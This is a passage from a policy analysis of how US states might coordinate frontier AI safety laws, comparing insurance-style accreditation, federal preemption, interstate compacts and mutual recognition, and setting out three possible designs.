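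Congress's consent might have changed the outcome, because it turns a compact into federal law, which prevails over a conflicting state statute. An AI compact's commission could therefore fill in details with some confidence without that consent, but it would be safer with it if it wanted to replace what member states had enacted. Seeking consent would mean giving up the main attraction of a compact, which is that states can set it up without a vote in Congress.

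### The legislators' working group

Legislators can also coordinate without forming an institution. In 2023 James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, started what became the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, in which legislators from more than forty states and both parties met to learn about AI and compare bills. Members hoped that common definitions would spare companies a patchwork of differing state laws.

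The bills that came out of these discussions dealt mostly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with frontier models. Colorado enacted one in 2024. Connecticut's Senate passed another that year, but it died in the House after the governor threatened a veto, and Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. Colorado has since replaced its law, removing what EPIC called "many important safety and testing requirements". The group could circulate a draft, but its members could not prevent a governor from vetoing it or a state from later replacing the law it had passed.

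The frontier laws did better than the discrimination bills with less organisation, since New York and Illinois took California's text more or less directly. California's law also imposed lighter duties on far fewer companies than those bills did, and that probably mattered more than the method of coordination.

### How the routes compare

| Route | Speed | Who drafts | A state that refuses | How the text changes |
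|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIC accreditation | More than five years from the ORSA model to the binding standard | State insurance commissioners | Its department risks accreditation; its insurers may face repeated examinations | New NAIC votes, then each legislature; manuals can update without one |
| Federal preemption | Immediate once enacted; no AI statute after nineteen months of attempts | Congress | Cannot refuse; its conflicting law loses force | Congress amends the statute |
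| Federal deadline | Three years for agents' licences; one or two for mortgage originators | Congress sets the minimum; state regulators write a model | 1999: no penalty if enough others acted. 2008: a federal agency steps in | Congress changes the minimum, then legislatures respond |
| Uniform Law Commission | About fifteen years for the Commercial Code; under four for the 1998 revision | Lawyers whom the states appoint | No penalty | Every legislature votes again |
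| Interstate compact | About four years to reach 26 states | The NAIC wrote the insurance compact; its commission writes the standards | Stays outside and keeps its own rules | The commission votes; members may opt out |
| Copying and working groups | Under a year for three frontier laws | Individual legislators | No penalty | Each legislature acts alone |

The speeds are not strictly comparable. The mortgage deadline looks fast because it is measured from when Congress acted, which leaves out the years in which Congress did nothing about mortgage brokers. For AI, getting Congress to act is the main obstacle to both preemption and a deadline. The frontier laws spread quickly, but only three of the fifty states have passed one, and the keenest states went first, as they did with the Commercial Code.

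A state's refusal matters most when the state is large. Under the voluntary routes, the holdouts have repeatedly been big states with enough market power to ignore the others, and the insurance compact still lacks three of the biggest. Frontier AI is different, at least for now, because California and New York already have laws and the states without them are mostly smaller or politically opposed to the idea. A developer that complies with the existing laws gives residents of those other states much of the same protection. A missing state like Wyoming would therefore do less damage than in insurance, where a weak regulator in one state can leave policyholders in all the others exposed.

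## Could accreditation work for frontier AI laws

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the NAIC's accreditation programme for frontier AI laws. *Do We Need a ‘NIST for the States’?* (Lenhart, 2025) comes closest. It suggests that states create an association, or expand an existing one, to do for them what the National Institute of Standards and Technology does for the federal government. The association would conduct shared research, represent the states in international standards bodies and issue harmonised frameworks. But the paper does not specify how the association would align state laws, and it proposes no penalty for states that ignore the association.

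OpenAI prefers a looser arrangement, in which states pass laws that mirror one another until the laws amount to a national standard. Its chief global affairs officer calls this "reverse federalism" in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). The first three states have done roughly this, and the approach depends on each new legislature choosing to copy the others.

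The case for accreditation is therefore a reconstruction from what made the programme work in insurance. It rests on six premises:

1. The state officials responsible for frontier AI can form a body of peers.
2. That body can agree on a model text.
3. Accreditation gives a state something it wants.
4. Each developer has one home supervisor whose work other states would trust.
5. Legislatures fear federal preemption enough to align their laws, and aligned laws would forestall it.
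6. The process is fast enough for the technology.

Insurance accreditation began with some of these conditions only partly met, so accreditation could still work for frontier AI laws if one of them is weak. But if accreditation gives states nothing they want, the new body can only recommend a model law and hope states adopt it, as the NAIC did with its early models.

### A body of peers

The NAIC's members all do the same job, but the officials who would join an AI association do different ones. Developers report incidents to an emergency services office in California, to an emergency management agency and the Attorney General in Illinois, and to an office inside the financial regulator in New York. Financial regulators and emergency agencies would struggle to judge each other's work, because the former know how to examine companies and the latter know how to respond to disasters.

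New York's department is probably the best prepared. It has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It also supervises insurers, so it has experience of both accreditation reviews and operating without accreditation.

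Attorneys general look more like peers, because they enforce all three laws. The National Association of Attorneys General already covers the fifty states, the District of Columbia and the territories, and a large bipartisan coalition of attorneys general has offered to work with Congress on AI. But attorneys general mostly act after a company has broken the law, and they do little of the routine supervision that an accreditation team reviews.

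A more basic problem is that only three states have a frontier law. The NAIC can ask a former senior regulator with no interest in the outcome to join a review, but no state has a former frontier AI regulator yet. Reviewers would also have little to read. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first annual report on safety incidents. New York's is due a year later, and Illinois's a year after that.

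The legislators behind the laws already work together. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) urged frontier companies to agree on a way of pacing development that outsiders could verify. The five signatories include lead sponsors from all three states. They could draft a common bill, but they don't run the agencies that an accreditation team would review.

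More states may soon have officials responsible for AI, though not necessarily with the same aims. R Street Institute's *A Sensible Approach to State AI Policy* describes a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group of mostly conservative state legislators. The bill would create a state office to coordinate AI policy and look for both gaps in existing law and rules that hold AI back. An association that included such offices would have more members, but they would agree less about its purpose.

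The three existing agencies could set up a council now and agree on forms and procedures. A peer review programme would probably have to wait several years.

### A common text

State AI laws already share most of their text, so they are closer to uniform wording than state insurance laws were in 1990. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared nine state bills, international codes and industry proposals and found four obligations in all of them. A developer must write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess its models' risks and reduce those risks.

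Republicans in Illinois also supported the text. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the state's Senate passed its bill by 52 to 5 and its House by 110 to 0. The sponsors included the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran. Republicans in other states may be harder to persuade, but these votes resemble the near-unanimous votes for the ORSA Model Act.

States disagree about whether to require audits. California's legislature added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and later removed it, and New York dropped a similar one after fierce opposition, as CSIS recounts. Illinois kept its requirement, and Michigan's bill contains one. The Massachusetts bill only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

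The NAIC's work on AI suggests that even an established association can struggle to agree. It adopted principles on insurers' use of AI in August 2020 and its model bulletin more than three years later. Its members still disagree about whether to write a model law. S&P Global (2025) reports that Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, told colleagues that if they failed to act, other state and federal bodies would step in. A text on frontier AI might be easier to agree on, since it would bind a handful of developers rather than thousands of insurers.

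The states would agree most easily on a standard that required no changes to their laws. All three could meet one that required a published framework, transparency reports, confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, and incident reports within fifteen days. California would fail if the standard required registration or incident reports within 72 hours. New York would fail if it required whistleblower protection, and both would fail if it required audits. Any standard that required more than the three laws have in common would put at least one founding member out of compliance. The NAIC faced the same problem and gave its members years to comply, but its members had reasons to make the effort.

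### Something a state wants

Insurance accreditation spares companies the repeated examinations they would otherwise face. Frontier developers face no comparable burden, because forty-seven states have no frontier AI law and the laws of California and New York provide for no examination that another state could waive.

If Wyoming stayed out of an AI accreditation programme, no developer would pay more, so none would have a reason to lobby Wyoming's legislature to join. Developers might even prefer Wyoming to stay out, since joining would give them another law to comply with. Most states also have no frontier developer to lose. This premise is currently the weakest of the six.

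If more states required audits, developers could have a stronger incentive to lobby for states to accept a single report. Suppose ten states required annual audits and each audit cost $2 million. A developer that needed a separate audit for each state would pay $20 million a year, while one that could use a single report everywhere would pay $2 million. The $18 million saving is 3.6 per cent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, which is enough to justify lobbying but would matter little to the largest developers.

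But a developer may not need accreditation to make that saving. State employees or contractors examine an insurer on behalf of a particular state, whereas in Illinois the developer hires the auditor. If the other nine states copied Illinois's rules, the developer could hire one firm and send the same report to all ten. It would need several audits only if the states required different work or different auditor qualifications. Accreditation would therefore become valuable only after the states had created the duplication its supporters want to prevent.

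Other states would also learn little by relying on Illinois's officials. The developer sends those officials a redacted copy of the audit report, and an official in Ohio can already read a redacted copy on the developer's website. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. To rely on the audit, the Ohio official would therefore have to trust the auditor, however good the Illinois agency is.

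Illinois legislators argued about who could act as an auditor under the state's AI bill. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes Curran objecting that nothing in an early draft would stop "my next-door neighbor" from doing so. Amendments tightened the qualifications, but the trade group TechNet still complained that no national standards or certifications existed. The House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The firms have until 2028 to prepare, about a year and a half from the bill's passage, as MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes.

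A common scheme for certifying auditors would address TechNet's complaint and might be the most useful part of accreditation to borrow. But it would certify private firms, so it would not pressure legislatures that had not passed a law.

Access to confidential information may be a better incentive. The public will see only annual, anonymised summaries of incident reports. When states without a frontier law demanded an explanation from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, they evidently wanted more information than they were entitled to see. Members of an accreditation programme could share incident reports if each could keep them confidential. The NAIC already expects accredited insurance departments to have the power to share confidential information with other states and to protect what they receive.

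The current AI laws only partly allow this. The New York State Senate's text lets the state's office send reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, and lists the need to coordinate with other agencies among the factors it should consider. CounselStack's copy of California's statute allows reports to be sent to "appropriate state agencies", and Illinois's wording is similar. In both states, this probably means the state's own agencies, so the legislatures would have to amend their laws. Even then, access to the reports might not persuade a reluctant legislature, because a state attorney general can often get information by subpoena.

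### One home supervisor

The obvious candidates for a developer's home supervisor are the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its headquarters, and these often differ.

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware wherever their offices are, because investors and lawyers know its corporate law. If each company's lead supervisor were the state where it is incorporated, Delaware could take that role for much of the industry without having a frontier AI law or an agency to apply one. A company can also reincorporate elsewhere without moving its engineers or computers.

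Headquarters is the better test, since the people who make safety decisions usually work there. New York and Illinois already require large developers to register the address of their principal place of business, but not their state of incorporation. This test would make California the home supervisor of several of the largest developers. California's office would gain expertise quickly and might do better work than many weaker offices would.

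Other states would have to trust California's Office of Emergency Services, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives them little reason to. It sets the longest deadline of the three laws for reporting incidents. It has the office receive and review reports but does not provide for regular examinations of the companies that send them. Illinois would give up a yearly audit and rely on an office that does not require one.

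Insurance regulators also depend on one another. Ohio relies on Iowa to supervise Iowa's insurers, and Iowa relies on Ohio in return, so each can reward or punish the other. For frontier AI, most of the reliance would be on California. New York could threaten to stop accepting California's supervision, but California would seldom need to accept New York's, because few developers would be based there. New York had enough market power to do without insurance accreditation for more than sixteen years, and California's position in AI would be even stronger.

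### Fear of Congress

State insurance commissioners had long-standing authority to defend, and their states had premium taxes to protect. Most states have no frontier AI law to protect, and supervising developers brings in no revenue beyond fees to cover its cost. A legislature that doubts the need for such a law may be willing to leave the subject to Congress.

The three states that have acted seem to take preemption seriously, since their interoperability clauses anticipate a federal law. But a legislature gives up nothing by including these clauses unless a federal standard appears, so they are weak evidence that other states would give up their own preferences to align.

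It is doubtful that aligning state laws would keep Congress from preempting them. A Carnegie Endowment history of federal preemption (2025) concludes that differences among state laws are not usually enough for Congress to displace them. The industry must also have a truly national market, in which economies of scale outweigh the benefits of local choice. Congress tends to act after conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before state regulation is entrenched.

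This pattern partly supports the premise. If accreditation kept conflicts between state laws from multiplying until those laws were well established, the usual time for federal preemption might pass. But frontier AI already has a national market, and aligning state laws would not change that.

Aligned laws can also make preemption easier. Lehane argues that because influential states have passed similar laws, Congress should find it easier to adopt their approach as a single national regime. The June 2026 draft took much of its content from the state laws it could have displaced. OpenAI treats uniform state laws as a starting point for a federal law, whereas the states used uniformity in insurance to argue that a federal law was unnecessary.

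The threat may also be weakening, since Representative Trahan now favours a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force. States would have to meet that minimum, but they would have less reason to accept a common text written by other states.

### From December 2026 to January 2032

If the states already had an association that followed the NAIC's rules, and it adopted a model frontier AI law in December 2026, the model would become binding for accreditation on 1 January 2032 under the NAIC's ordinary calendar. The table compares this timeline with those for an expedited vote and for a change to a technical manual that state laws already incorporate.

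| Stage | Ordinary calendar | Expedited vote | Manual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Model adopted, December 2026 | Model adopted, December 2026 | Change proposed, June 2027 |
| Committee | Public testimony, summer 2027 | Three-fourths vote, spring 2027 | Approval, August 2027 |
| Full membership | Votes to open comment, fall 2027 | 60 per cent vote, summer 2027 | No separate vote if nobody comments within ten days |
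| Comment period | All of 2028 | Waived | At least 30 days |
| Final votes | Summer and fall 2029 | None | None |
| Binding | 1 January 2032 | Around the start of 2030 | 1 January 2028 |

The ordinary route takes five years and one month, so a standard that became binding in January 2027 would have started as a model law in late 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Founding the association and writing the model law would take additional time, and the NAIC allows about a year for the writing alone.

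Frontier models change much faster than that. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026. In April, Anthropic released Mythos to a restricted group. Its reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release, according to CSIS. In June, President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary reviews, and on 12 June the government barred foreign citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. The federal government took two months to respond, and the NAIC might not have held its next national meeting in that time.

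An expedited vote would save about two years. The date in the table assumes the pace of the 2019 reinsurance revisions, which states had roughly three years to adopt. The association could set an earlier deadline, but legislatures would still have to pass the law. By the summer of 2027 most would have finished that year's session, and Texas would not have another regular session until 2029. Texas therefore could not meet a deadline of 1 January 2029 unless its governor called a special session.

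Legislatures can move quickly when they want to. The Illinois Senate received the first floor amendment to SB 315 on 11 May 2026, and both chambers had passed the bill by 29 May. With a finished text and no determined opposition from the companies, a few weeks were enough. An AI association that skipped the year of comment and shortened the grace period could probably get willing states to act within a single session. Unwilling states would still need the pressure accreditation is supposed to supply.

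A manual could change in under seven months, as the ORSA manual did in 2026. An AI manual might define which losses of control a developer must report, and so settle whether incidents like the Hugging Face attack count. But California and Illinois define a critical safety incident in their statutes, so their legislatures would first have to replace those definitions with a reference to the manual. New York's office can make regulations, which might let it adopt some reporting changes without another bill. If a statute did refer to the manual, a developer could challenge the reference in court as a transfer of legislative power to a private body, the objection that Schwarcz makes to the NAIC's manuals.

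Slow changes to statutes would matter less if the statutes said little about particular technology. All three laws require large developers to review their own frameworks at least once a year, so a framework can cover dangers that the legislature never considered. Thresholds and definitions will go out of date sooner. Five years is too slow for updating them, and even the expedited route would probably leave them out of date for a time.

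State insurance regulators admitted that their rule-making on AI had to speed up (Hilton, *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*). Bores and colleagues expect AI to advance faster than governments can currently act, so they turned to the companies, though they did not regard company action as a substitute for law.

### Three designs

Changing the design can partly work around the weak premises. The first option below is closest to the NAIC programme, and the others keep only parts of it.

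| Design | Who must act | What a refusing state loses | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accredit state AI offices and accept their audits | State agencies found an association; each legislature requires audits and a rule on accepting them | Developers based there may face repeated audits | Too few states require audits, or California stays out |
| Add mutual recognition to existing laws | Legislatures in California, New York and Illinois | Other states may not accept reports filed there | Developers report to whichever state asks least |
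| Preempt only states without an accredited law | Congress, then each state legislature | Authority over frontier developers passes to the federal government | Congress does not act, or sets the wrong minimum |

**Accrediting state offices.** Each participating state would require developers to get a yearly audit and would create an office able to check the audits. The association would review both the state's law and the office's work. If a developer's home state was accredited, other states would accept the audit it oversaw. Otherwise, they could demand their own.

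The sanction would fall mainly on states where developers have their headquarters, especially California. If California refused to join and New York and Illinois then ordered separate audits of California's developers, those companies would have a reason to lobby the state to join. But New York doesn't require audits, and Illinois would probably accept a single private report. A state where no developer is based would lose nothing by refusing to join. This design depends on more existing law than the other two designs, and at present it would put pressure on very few legislatures.

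The three legislatures could adopt mutual recognition by extending their interoperability clauses, which now recognise only federal standards, to the laws of other states. A developer that reported an incident to New York within 72 hours could then meet California's reporting requirement by sending it a copy of the report. The legislatures could pass these amendments in 2027 without founding an association.

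As a safeguard, the existing clauses require the other rule to be substantially equivalent to the state's own or stricter. California could accept a report that met New York's deadline, but New York would not have to accept one that met only California's fifteen-day deadline. If a legislature dropped this requirement to make recognition simpler, every developer could choose the slowest deadline.

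SB 3444, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, would have recognised outside standards. Developers that complied with it, whether directly or through European Union rules or a federal agreement, would have been protected from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Accepting a weak outside standard is a much more serious mistake when it also protects a company from lawsuits than when it only saves some paperwork.

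Mutual recognition would save developers a modest amount of work and give states an incentive to keep their rules equivalent. It would not help bring in a fourth state, and nobody would check whether the agencies read the reports they accept. California could decline to take part without much harm to anyone, since developers would keep filing there.

Congress could use conditional preemption, setting minimum terms and letting each state apply them through its own accredited law. Federal rules would take over in any state that missed the deadline for passing one. The SAFE Act did something similar for mortgage licensing, and all fifty states eventually passed a law.

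This is the only one of the three designs that gives Wyoming a reason to act, provided its legislators would rather supervise developers than leave the job to the federal government. If they wouldn't, the federal rules would still cover Wyoming's residents. California would probably seek accreditation, because otherwise it would have to give up SB 53 and leave the developers based there to federal supervision.

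Conditional preemption might also narrow the dispute over the June draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judges it harmful on balance as written because of its sweeping preemption. Conditional preemption would keep federal rules everywhere while letting willing states stay involved. Companies that want a single regulator would gain less from it, so they might oppose it.

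The choice of accreditor would be contentious. A federal agency might refuse to accredit California for political reasons, particularly under an administration that has set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An association of state officials would be judging its own members, as the NAIC did when it certified enough states to prevent a federal licensing body for insurance agents. A detailed test in the statute and a right to challenge decisions in court would help with both problems. The design's main weakness is that Congress has to pass it, and Congress has not passed any of the simpler bills.

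### A weak common standard

All three designs could make state laws uniform and still do little for safety. CSIS found that states have enacted modest bills that mirror what companies were already doing, while stricter bills have failed. New York gave up its ban on risky deployments to match California, without pressure from an accrediting body. An association that needed 60 per cent of its members to agree would probably settle on something close to California's text.

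Industry support could pull the standard in the same direction. Lehane wants states to keep to safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, and warns against "policy creep". Lehane also thinks states should not carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts could do better. The last point has some force, since a state emergency agency cannot easily test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. But a company that supports a law on these conditions may oppose a state that goes further. The mutual insurers took a similar position on the ORSA Act, offering not to oppose it where legislatures kept to its terms.

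A minimum standard would not forbid stricter laws, but states might weaken theirs to match it, as several did after the NAIC relaxed its rule on dividends. If a national standard left out audits, Illinois could be tempted to drop its audit requirement, because developers could tell legislators that the state would stay accredited without it.

Even a weak model law could make some difference if every state enacted it. A developer that failed to report an incident in fifty states, each with California's maximum fine, could owe $50 million, compared with $3 million under the three current laws. But if the states agreed to leave enforcement to the developer's home state, the maximum would fall to $1 million. Relying on the home state's supervision saves companies money, but it could also remove most of the deterrent unless the other states kept the right to impose their own fines.

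The association might do more good by reviewing how agencies use their powers. The three laws already match closely, but they don't specify how an agency should analyse the reports it receives. A practice standard could require each office to employ someone able to assess incident reports, review each report within a set number of days, and record what it did next. NAIC standards of this kind don't require a year of comment or a new vote in the legislature. But GAO found them to be the weakest part of insurance accreditation, so copying the NAIC's rules would not be enough. Reviewers would need to read individual reports and check what the office did about them.
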